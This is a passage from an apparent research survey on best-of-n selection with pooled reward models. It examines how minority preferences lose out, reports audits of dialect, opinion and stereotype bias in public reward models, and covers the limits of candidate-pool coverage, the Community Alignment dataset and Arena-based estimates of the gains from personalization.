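Whether a minority loses from selection by a pooled score depends on how its ranking of the candidates compares with the pooled ranking.

Beirami and colleagues give a simple way to work out the best possible result. Draw 17 responses from the base model, give 16 to best-of-n and keep one as its opponent. The highest-scoring of the 17 is equally likely to be any of them, so best-of-16 has it with probability 16/17, or about 94%. This is also the average quantile of the selected response, provided that ties are rare. The figures for three kinds of annotator group follow directly:

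| The group's ranking of responses | Average quantile of the selected response, by that ranking |
|---|---|
| Same as the pooled score | 16/17, or 0.94 |
| Unrelated to the pooled score | 1/2 |
| Reverse of the pooled score | 1/17, or 0.06 |

A single response from the base model would give every group an average of 1/2. So a group with unrelated preferences gains nothing from the extra computation, while a group with reversed preferences would be much better off without selection.

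Most groups probably fall somewhere in between, since people who disagree about length may still agree about accuracy. Suppose each group's rewards for the base model's responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the pooled score is an average of the two groups' rewards, weighted by their shares of the labels. This simplifies actual pooled training, which follows the Borda count more closely than a weighted average.

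The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A group's gain is 1.77 times the correlation between its rewards and the pooled score. Each cell below shows the majority's gain, then the minority's, in standard deviations.

| Correlation between the two groups' rewards | Labels split 80/20 | Labels split 60/40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1.77 / 1.77 | 1.77 / 1.77 |
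| 0.5 | 1.73 / 1.16 | 1.62 / 1.42 |
| 0 (independent) | 1.71 / 0.43 | 1.47 / 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 1.71 / −0.49 | 1.34 / 0.33 |
| −1 (opposed) | 1.77 / −1.77 | 1.77 / −1.77 |

With independent preferences, both minorities gain, because their preferences count toward the pooled score and a response that the minority loves can win if the majority also likes it reasonably well. But the 20% minority gains only 0.43, while selection by its own group score would give it 1.77. Whether this is unfair depends on the comparison, since the minority does better than it would without selection but much worse than the majority.

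The minority starts to lose in absolute terms when the correlation falls below −b/a, where a and b are the majority's and minority's shares of the labels. That threshold is −0.25 for an 80/20 split and −0.67 for a 60/40 split. A larger minority can therefore disagree with the majority quite strongly and still benefit. If the two groups are completely opposed, being larger doesn't help the minority, and a 49% minority would lose the same 1.77 as a 20% one. The running example is close to this case, because its annotators care only about length.

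The number of candidates changes the size of these gains and losses but not their direction. The factor of 1.77 falls to 1.03 for n = 4 and rises to about 2.34 for n = 64. A developer who increases n to improve results for the majority will also improve them for a minority with mildly different preferences, but worsen them for a minority with opposed ones.

The majority also gives up little at 80/20. Its gain is at least 1.71 at every correlation in the table, so its members would hardly notice whether the minority's preferences resemble their own.

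### The win-rate defence

Sriraman and Block's optimality proof is still the best theoretical case for best-of-n. It compares the win rate of best-of-n with that of any method that can only sample from the base model and look up reward scores.

The bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better system has two parts. One is roughly n·ε, where ε measures how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two typical responses is better. This part grows with n because drawing more responses gives more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. The other part reflects how rarely the base model writes responses like the better system's, and it shrinks as n grows. The best n balances the two parts, and no method can beat the resulting guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor across all cases.

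Earlier work found best-of-n suboptimal for average reward. Sriraman and Block explain that those proofs relied on rare responses with unusually high reward, which raise the average considerably but hardly affect the win rate. They think win rate is usually the better goal, partly because developers observe only comparisons. It is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists if nobody can measure it.

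Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that only a form of win rate meets two conditions that they argue any measure based on comparison data alone should meet. First, when the system and its opponent each have one fixed response, the measure should rise with the share of judges who prefer the system's. Second, when prompts or responses vary, the measure should weight each case by how often it occurs. A developer may still transform the preference probabilities first with any increasing function, for example to give more weight to avoiding responses that nearly everyone dislikes.

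This argument is serious because any other measure needs more data or assumptions. But a win rate over a mixed population depends on how many people prefer each kind of answer. In the running example, best-of-16 almost always returns a short answer. Suppose judges compare its answers with single answers from the base model and count two answers of the same kind as a tie. The 60 people who like short answers give the system a win rate of 75%, and the 40 who like detail give it 25%. The overall win rate is 55%, which a developer would report as an improvement.

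The second condition also matters for fairness. If a system alternates between two ways of responding, its score must be the weighted average of their separate scores, so mixing can never do better than always using the higher-scoring one. In the running example, any system that sometimes returned a detailed answer would have a lower win rate, whatever increasing function the developer chose. The condition is reasonable for measuring the quality of individual responses, but it rules out any credit for sharing good results among people over time. The theorem therefore does not show that such sharing has no value.

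The optimality proof uses a single "true reward." If that reward is the minority's ranking, ε is the rate at which the pooled score disagrees with the minority. In the 80/20 case with independent preferences, the pooled score orders about 8% of pairs differently from the majority and 42% differently from the minority. With opposed preferences, it disagrees with the minority on every pair. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee depends on a small ε, so it is of little use to the minority.

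Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that prevents a large n from making results worse. It draws many candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M, where the developer chooses M. This limits the damage when the reward model overrates a few unusual responses, but it would not help the 40 people who like detail. If half the candidates are short and all of these score higher than the rest, the top quarter contains only short answers, and the system returns a short answer virtually every time.

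Selection without a single score can also depend on how many people prefer each response. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) defines preference as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. Its method, Best-of-Nash, applies the goal of Nash learning to selection by estimating this probability for every pair of candidates and then computing a lottery over them. If one candidate beats each of the others with 51% support, the lottery gives it all the probability. The lottery spreads its probability only when no such candidate exists, for example when majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The lottery can therefore help when majorities conflict, but not when the same majority wins every comparison.

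Counting how many people prefer each answer can also give a poor result for the population as a whole. Gölz and colleagues showed this in theory, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example based on a survey about buying electric vehicles. The respondents were 48% Democrats, 45% Republicans and 7% people who chose neither party. The Borda count's top answer was only the second or third preference of each group. The average of the groups' estimated rewards favoured a different answer, the first preference of Republicans and the second preference of people who chose neither party.

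Computing that average required knowing each person's group and having a model for turning their choices into rewards. Zhang and Ranganath are right that pooled comparisons provide neither.

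## Which groups public reward models favour

Best-of-n selection amplifies a reward model's preferences, so even a weak preference matters if it consistently disadvantages the same people. Several research teams have looked for such preferences in public reward models, which any developer can download and use to pick responses. They compared the scores these models gave to texts that differ in dialect, in the opinion they express or in how they portray a social group.

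### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, and on what they call White Mainstream English. They used examples from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They removed the examples containing code and used software to rewrite the other 1,843 in AAL, with rules for grammar and for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

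All 17 models were less likely to score the preferred response above the other one in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 percentage points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models. On the PIN question, one model ranked a refusal above a response that supplied a PIN when all the text was in mainstream English, but reversed the order in AAL.

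They then compared the scores of the two versions of each text. The table gives the range of Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by its typical spread. Positive values mean the mainstream English version scored higher.

| Texts compared | Cohen's d across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Machine-translated responses | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Machine-translated responses to mainstream prompts | 0.39 to 0.96 |
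| Machine-translated responses to AAL prompts | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Human-written texts without prompts | −0.65 to 0.34 |

If these figures use the spread of differences within pairs, as is usual for a paired test, the first row means the mainstream version scored higher in roughly 67% to 85% of pairs.

The dialect of the prompt made little difference. The average effect was 0.62 for prompts in mainstream English and 0.57 for prompts in AAL, so these scores would steer replies to AAL speakers towards mainstream English. Some AAL speakers may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable than a mainstream one, including on trustworthiness. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the reward model distinguishes good responses less reliably, whichever dialect the user prefers.

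On the human-written texts, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two had no clear preference. These texts were mostly tweets, which are quite unlike the responses reward models normally score. But the machine translations are also unusual, with spellings such as "rememba" and "respeck". A dialect classifier gave the translated responses an average AAL score of 0.10, compared with 0.06 before translation and 0.39 for the human-written AAL. Some of the large effects in the first three rows may therefore be a penalty for odd spelling.

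*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found that the preference varies. Reward models scored isolated words found only in AAL above those found only in mainstream English. In full reasoning problems, however, AAL incurred penalties that depended on the task and the model.

### Opinions

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), an earlier audit by the same researcher, examined whose opinions seven open reward models match. Its main dataset, OpinionQA, contains 493 questions from Pew Research surveys and the answers of 60 groups of Americans defined by traits such as age, income and religion.

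For each question, the reward model scores every possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, so scores of 1 and 0 become 73% and 27%. The audit then measures the distance between these probabilities and the share of the group that chose each answer. If 60% of a group chose the first answer, the distance is 0.13 and the alignment is 1 minus that, or 0.87. The group's overall alignment is its average over all questions.

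The seven models ranked the groups in similar orders. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.8), and much lower for education (0.42), ethnicity (0.3) and citizenship (0.05). The best-matched groups were people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while those with more extreme political views ranked poorly. This pattern is surprising if reward models simply reflect their annotators, whom Gârbacea describes as mostly Western and educated.

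The measure may explain part of the pattern. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers, softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities, which are closer to the answers of a divided group than to those of a group whose members mostly agree. People with extreme political views probably agree with each other more often, so they would rank low for every such model, whichever answers it scored highest.

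Alignment also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect best-of-n selection. If the two scores above were 0.5 and 0, the probabilities would be 62% and 38%, and alignment with the same group would rise from 0.87 to 0.98. The consistent ordering of groups is therefore good evidence that the models share something, but weaker evidence about which group's favourite answer best-of-n selection would return.

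Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of the target group to the prompt, in three formats. Most models matched the group better without the description. A developer with a pooled reward model probably can't make it serve a minority just by describing the user in the prompt.

### Averages that mislead

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for social bias and examined five closely. The five included Skywork-8B and ArmoRM-8B, the two most downloaded of the dedicated reward models they tested. One of their datasets, StereoSet, offers two ways to continue a short text, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. These are the results for Skywork-8B, converted from log-odds into percentages:

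| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The overall figure looks almost neutral because the preferences for gender and occupational stereotypes cancel out the preferences against racial and religious ones. The religion result could be due to chance because it rests on too few pairs, but the other three are clear. The gender result is typical, since 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven disfavoured them.

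Even when gender bias is reported separately, the result can depend on the test. On WinoGender, which uses sentence pairs that differ only in their pronouns, ArmoRM-8B scored the male version higher about as often as the female version. On StereoSet, it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of WinoGender pairs, but in 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion.

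In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated eight academic disciplines as occupational groups and collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each. They used eight reward models to score each real abstract as a response to a prompt asking for an abstract for its title. If the abstracts are equally good across disciplines, the average scores should be equal. In every model, at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines had significantly different averages.

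Song and colleagues expressed each model's largest gap between groups as a percentage of its average score. The gap ranged from 10% for ArmoRM-8B to 263% for a Tulu model, but these percentages are not comparable between models. If two groups average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the overall average. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing any comparison between responses.

The gaps also don't show that economists, say, would receive worse answers than physicists. If every abstract on economics scores 2 points lower, best-of-n still selects the same response to an economics prompt, because it compares only responses to that prompt. But if a developer uses rejection sampling and keeps the highest-scoring responses across all prompts, the gap would leave fewer responses about economics in the training data.

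### What causes the tilt

The most obvious reason public reward models might favour some groups is the make-up of their annotators. To test this, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They used DPO to train seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

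Training on feedback from liberals instead of conservatives raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, and feedback from White instead of Black participants had almost the same effect. Training on women's feedback instead of men's reduced toxicity by about 3 points. All three effects were statistically significant. But the higher-scoring models are not necessarily better for everyone. Black participants had rated the same responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the two groups may have different ideas of emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may fit one group's idea better than the other's.

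The effects may be small because people in each demographic group also disagreed with each other. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Recruiting more people from an underrepresented group would therefore not guarantee more support for any particular minority taste.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined the ratings. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, while training on majority votes reduced it by 0.158. Keeping every rating gives the model more examples, but that can't fully explain the difference, because averaging the ratings for each response worked almost as well, at 0.229. Discarding dissent seems to lose useful information. The experiment does not show which group benefits from keeping dissenting ratings, and the researchers trained language models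 directly, without a reward model.

Pooling explains the dialect results less convincingly. Mire and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on the public datasets behind most of their 17 models and found average AAL scores of only 0.05 to 0.08. If few responses are in AAL, annotators rarely get to judge it, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other text.

The choice of training examples can also hurt a group, even if no annotator expresses a view about that group. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes an experiment in which reward models scored every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" one of its lowest scores, alongside fragments of computer code. The paper suggests that words for minority groups appear mostly in unsafe responses,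 which annotators reject, so the model learns to mark down the words themselves. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

A reward model's preferences also depend partly on the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Meta's Llama models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma models did so for words about relationships, such as "love". The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43.

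The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between their scores narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, several times the size of the WebGPT dataset. Reward models built on Qwen, another open model family, still differed from both after 100,000. This is strong evidence that pretraining affects scores, because nothing else differed between the reward models. However, the evidence concerns broad values and one-word answers, and does not connect either base model to a particular group of people.

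Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, blame the preference data instead. They trained reward models from seven base models on Reddit comments about legal problems, treating upvotes as preferences, and then added statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of otherwise identical responses. A reward model built on Llama 2 scored responses beginning "I am a woman." higher than those beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time, and "I am black." higher than "I am white." about 79% of the time. Such statements strongly affected the scores from all seven reward models, which Kumar and colleagues take as a sign that the bias came from the shared dataset.

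That inference is weaker evidence than the experiment by Christian and colleagues. The summary for the seven models averages the strength of the reactions without their direction, so it doesn't show that they all favoured the same people. The base models may also have picked up similar associations from similar web text. Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding modified examples to the training data, but that doesn't show that the original data caused it.

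The most likely explanation is that the base model provides the initial preferences, and the comparisons change them only where there are enough relevant examples. This would explain why AAL fares badly on machine-translated text even though almost nobody voted against it. In Elle's tests of base models, the same text in AAL and in mainstream English produced less similar training updates than two unrelated mainstream texts did. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a reward model's base model family predicted stereotype avoidance better than its benchmark rank did. But models in the same family often share preference data too, and none of these experiments varied the annotators, the pooling and the base model together.

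### From scores to selected responses

The audits indicate which groups best-of-n selection will favour, but not how strongly, because they compare two versions of the same text and so remove the differences in quality that real candidates would have.

Suppose a base model writes in AAL and mainstream English equally often, and the candidates' other qualities vary as in the earlier best-of-16 calculation. If the dialect gap is 0.3 standard deviations of the scores within a dialect, selection returns a mainstream response 63% of the time. If the gap is 1.5 standard deviations, this rises to 95%. The effect sizes in the dialect audit are compatible with either case because they are based on the spread between paired versions, not between candidates.

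A small change in the prompt can also reverse a preference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the reward model InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When they added an instruction to continue the text, it preferred the relevant sentence about 87% of the time. They predict that best-of-n selection with a model that prefers irrelevant sentences would favour less relevant responses, but they did not test this.

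The candidates also limit what selection can do. If the base model never writes in African American Language (AAL), the reply will be in mainstream English whatever the reward model prefers.

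## Preferences missing from the candidate pool: the Community Alignment dataset

A selection rule, whether fair or biased, can only choose from the responses the base model generates. If the base model generates the kind of response a group wants with probability q, then n independent draws include at least one such response with probability 1−(1−q)^n, as in the earlier calculation for the majority's style.

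| How often the base model writes the response | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

If each draw has a 1% chance of being a response that suits a group, sixteen draws include at least one such response about 15% of the time. Best-of-16 can't return one more often than that, even if the selector is fair and the group makes up 90% of annotators.

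The real figure may be lower, because the formula assumes the response is equally rare on every prompt. If the base model produces it 10% of the time on a tenth of prompts and never on the others, the average is still 1%, but sixteen draws include the response on only 8% of prompts.

A better selection rule doesn't remove this limit. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that every method that chooses by sampling from the base model depends on how well that model covers good responses. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a number of draws that is enough for best-of-n if it selects by the right reward. For a response with 1% probability, about 600 draws guarantee a result within 5% of the ideal. The formula above requires only about 300, but both numbers far exceed the 10 to 30 draws that developers usually report.

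### What people chose and what models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares the values people want in chatbot responses with the values that models express. Its team, based mainly at Meta, is separate from the one behind *Diverging Preferences*. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would want secular advice. A base model that writes only secular replies can't satisfy the first group.

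The study used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour autonomy, tolerance and a say in public decisions.

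The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four responses to each. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers picked the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. They scored a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1, and averaged each person's scores. They did the same for survival and self-expression.

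In every country, the scores centred on "balanced", with many people on each side of both dimensions. The distributions looked similar across the five countries, so most of the variation was between people in the same country.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. A judge built on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one, and it matched the researchers' hand labels 80–91% of the time. In English, almost all the models scored on average on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

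The 41% figure is less certain than the finding that the models are one-sided, because it leaves out every case where someone picked the default Llama response. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. The researchers excluded these cases because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave one side two options. But excluding them also removes much of the evidence that people like what models already write.

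It also leaves very few choices per person. About 70% of the prompts tested these two dimensions, so an average American's scores are based on five or six choices in total. With so few, some people would get extreme scores by chance even if everyone had the same tastes.

The most useful result for best-of-n is that, on average, 15% of sets of four responses from one model contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response. With sixteen draws, the first figure would be between 15% and 48%, and the second between 30% and 76%. The low ends apply if the model always writes such responses on a few prompts and never on the others, and the high ends apply if it is equally likely to write one on every prompt.

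### Why repeated sampling gives near-copies

Developers usually get different candidates by sampling repeatedly at a temperature above 0. Temperature controls how random each word choice is. At 0, the model always picks the most probable next word, and at 1, it picks each word with the probability it estimated for that word.

This randomness often changes little more than the wording. When Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", it began all four responses with "Of course! I'm here to chat" and asked what the user would like to talk about. Across the 21 models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 didn't consistently widen the range of values in their responses.

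*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang et al., 2026) traces the problem to how models distribute probability over the next word. A few suitable words get most of it, while many others rank far lower, mixed in with unsuitable ones. A higher temperature takes probability away from the top words, but much of it goes to words that make no sense. Filtering out improbable words prevents nonsense but also reduces variety, and the loss compounds with each word. If a filter keeps 90% of the suitable options at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the suitable responses remain possible.

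Using several models helps only to a limited extent. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared five open models with people on three creative tasks, including thinking of new uses for everyday objects and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it in meaning. At temperature 1, a model covered 50–55% of human responses on average, while an equally large sample of other people covered about 89%. The gap was largest for unusual responses. Pooling the models' outputs increased coverage, but with diminishing gains, and the pool still covered less than the human sample. The five models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but *The One-Word Census* (2026) also found that answers converge across 105 language models.

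A model may be able to produce responses that it rarely gives. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and concluded that the models can write varied poems but usually don't. Variety appeared in very large samples and in response to unusual prompts. If this is also true of values, changing the prompt may widen the pool with much less compute than drawing more candidates.

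### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of response in a set makes similar responses less likely. They prompt the model once to generate four responses that "represent diverse values" and to mark where each begins, so that the output is easy to split into four candidates. Because the model writes the responses one after another in a single output, each can differ from those already written.

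With this prompt, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival response from 30% to 53%. The prompt didn't mention either value. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's responses now welcomed the break and another suggested spending just five minutes on the task.

The instruction must have made traditional and survival responses more common overall, because negative correlation alone can't explain these gains. Negative correlation helps most when a kind of response has a one-in-four chance on each draw. Four independent draws then include it 68% of the time, while four draws that never repeat a kind always include it. If each draw's chances had stayed the same on every prompt, avoiding repetition could have raised 15% to at most 22%, and 30% to at most 44%. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes a related method, verbalized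 sampling, which asks for several candidates and their probabilities in one request.

A wider pool will also contain responses that many people like less. The researchers produced the survey's hand-picked responses in a similar way, by asking Llama for several answers with different perspectives, and Americans usually preferred the default to all of them. A selector therefore has to predict who prefers which response. Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect preferences but did not test it with best-of-n. A biased reward model could still reject the added candidates in that setting.

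### Learning preferences from a wider pool

The same shortage affects training. If annotators compare only secular responses, a religious annotator's choices can't show a preference for religious ones, and the reward model can't learn that preference no matter how many of these labels it is trained on.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used about 6,000 prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with many conversations about values. They generated the candidates in three ways, and a GPT-4o judge played an annotator who always chose the response closest to one particular value. They trained Llama models on these choices, and the judge then compared the trained models' answers with the originals'. These are the win rates for Llama 3.3 70B after DPO, where 50% means no improvement:

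| Value to learn | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Drawing candidates from 21 models barely helped, but changing the prompt for a single model helped a lot. Even secular-rational and self-expression preferences became easier to learn, because a comparison is informative only if the candidates differ. When all four express the same values, the judge has to pick one at random.

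The researchers tried four training methods on two sizes of Llama. Negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of the 32 combinations of method, model and value. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples, which left it worse than the original.

This is strong evidence that the choice of candidates limits what a model can learn, since the same judge supplied the labels and the evaluation throughout. The evidence for this prompt is narrower. The prompt calls for diverse values and the test measured values, so it may not help people who disagree about length or tone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. The simulated annotators also judged responses on only one criterion, which makes their preferences easier to learn than those of real people.

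### The dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 preference comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44% of all comparisons.

In each comparison, an annotator picked a favourite from four responses by Llama 3.3 70B. At the start of a conversation, three of these were negatively correlated samples and one was the default response. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated samples.

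In Community Alignment, at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. MultiPref, one of the datasets in the earlier tests of split pairs, has only four annotators per pair, so it is more likely to miss minority tastes. If 20% of people prefer a particular response, a random group of four includes none of them 41% of the time, compared with 11% for a group of ten. The median annotator in Community Alignment also made 67 comparisons, which should make it easier to group people by their choices.

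The dataset also has gaps. As *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, annotators marked only their favourite of four responses, so the data don't show how they would rank the other three. Each choice settles three of the six possible pairs. The instructions were in English, so annotators needed some English, which probably excluded many people with less education. Zhang and colleagues provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

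### Acceptable responses that lose

When the pool does contain several good candidates, a selector that returns one discards the others. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how often the discarded candidates have wide support. They chose Malaysia because its ethnic, religious and regional groups can have different but equally reasonable views of the same question. For example, one person might date the country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

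The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to turn them into prompts about matters such as religion, language and government. To get varied responses, they told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to agree with the position in each prompt, GPT-5-Nano to disagree and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to weigh both sides, though the models didn't always follow these instructions. Each prompt's responses went to three of the 20 Malaysian participants, who judged each response separately as acceptable or not, so they could accept all three or none.

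A response had majority support if at least two of its three raters accepted it. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support. On those prompts, training or selection that keeps only the most accepted response would discard at least one other response with majority support.

The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted responses, which they did in 625 of 963 ratings (65%). If every rating were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have two or more responses with majority support. The figure is therefore not evidence that different communities preferred different responses. If all three raters must accept a response, the share of prompts with two or more accepted responses falls to 21.5%, close to the 18% that independent ratings would give.

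Losing to another candidate is poor evidence that a response is bad. Gemini's responses received 31% of all acceptances but won only 13% of prompts, although the researchers' tie-breaking method may have contributed to the gap. Standard comparisons don't record this support because annotators have to choose a winner even when they would accept either response.

The discarded responses matter more when some raters rejected the winner. In all four examples that Chua and colleagues describe in detail, all three raters accepted the winner, so none would have received an unacceptable response. But on about 20 prompts, the top responses tied without unanimous support, so at least one rater would have rejected whichever response won. If different people reject each of the tied responses, returning both or alternating between them would keep the same people from losing every time.

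## Choosing for the average user: evidence from Arena votes

When a selector uses one score for everybody, people with unusual tastes lose something, but it is hard to say how much. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) use votes on Arena, a website where people compare language models, to estimate this loss. They pick from the same candidates once by the average user's taste, roughly as a pooled reward model does, and once by the taste of the person who asked.

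### A choice model built from votes

On Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and can pick one, declare a tie or reject both. Fradkin and colleagues used 128,317 English-language comparisons from mid-2024 and mid-2025. They measured thirteen features of each response, including its length, tables, emoji and links, and had a language model score its factual accuracy from 0 to 10.

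Their choice model combines these into a utility, a number for how much user i values a response:

$$V_i = \beta_i \cdot x - a_i\,L(s) + \delta$$

Here x lists the response's style features and some attributes of the model that wrote it, and β_i is the user's taste for each. L(s) is the penalty for an accuracy score of s, and a_i is how much the user cares about accuracy. δ covers anything else that makes one model's responses more popular than another's. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two responses' utilities into the probability of each choice, so the choice model in effect gives every user a personal reward score. The choice model also allows tastes to vary with the type of prompt.

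Arena links few votes to the same person, so the researchers estimated how widely tastes vary rather than what any particular voter likes. They assumed that most tastes follow a normal distribution and inferred its spread from how voters' choices changed with the features of the two responses.

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes. A user with average tastes picks a response that scores 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one that scores 3 about 73% of the time. Users disagree more about style. A user with average tastes slightly prefers a response with a table, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the same response without one, which is close to the 60/40 split in the running example. Arena voters disagree much less about length, the subject of that example. At equal accuracy, only about 9% prefer shorter responses.

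### Average taste against personal taste

To test the two ways of selecting, Fradkin and colleagues collected one response from each of ten models for each of 4,916 Arena prompts. They then simulated 1,000 users by drawing tastes from the estimated distribution. The baseline always returns the response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility.

Selection by average taste beats this baseline 54% of the time, counting identical picks as half a win. The margin is small partly because selection by average taste returns Gemini's response, the same pick as the baseline, on 61% of prompts. Selection by personal taste beats the baseline 65% of the time. The two selectors pick different responses in 64% of cases, and in those cases the user prefers the personal pick 68% of the time. Measured in utility, where a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of being preferred, the average gain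 over the baseline is 0.25 for average taste and 0.81 for personal taste.

The average-taste selector is a generous stand-in for a pooled reward model because it accounts for how strongly users feel, whereas pooled training follows something closer to the Borda count. If the choice model is right, no rule that ignores who is asking can gain more than 0.25 on average from these candidates, so a real pooled reward model could at best match the selector.

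Selecting by the user's own tastes does better than selecting by average tastes, as expected, because a selector that knows the user's tastes exactly can always fall back on the average-taste pick. In the simulation, knowing the user's tastes accounts for an estimated 69% of the total gain.

### Repeated draws from one model

Best-of-n draws every candidate from the same base model, so choosing among ten responses from ten models only approximates it. In an appendix, Fradkin and colleagues come closer by drawing nine more responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro for nearly all of the prompts and having both selectors choose among the first k. Each cell shows the win rate against the baseline, then the average gain in utility.

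| Candidates (k) | Gemini draws, average taste | Gemini draws, personal taste | Different models, average taste | Different models, personal taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% / 0.16 | 55% / 0.24 | 51% / 0.11 | 55% / 0.28 |
| 3 | 54% / 0.22 | 57% / 0.34 | 52% / 0.15 | 58% / 0.42 |
| 5 | 55% / 0.27 | 58% / 0.44 | 53% / 0.19 | 61% / 0.59 |
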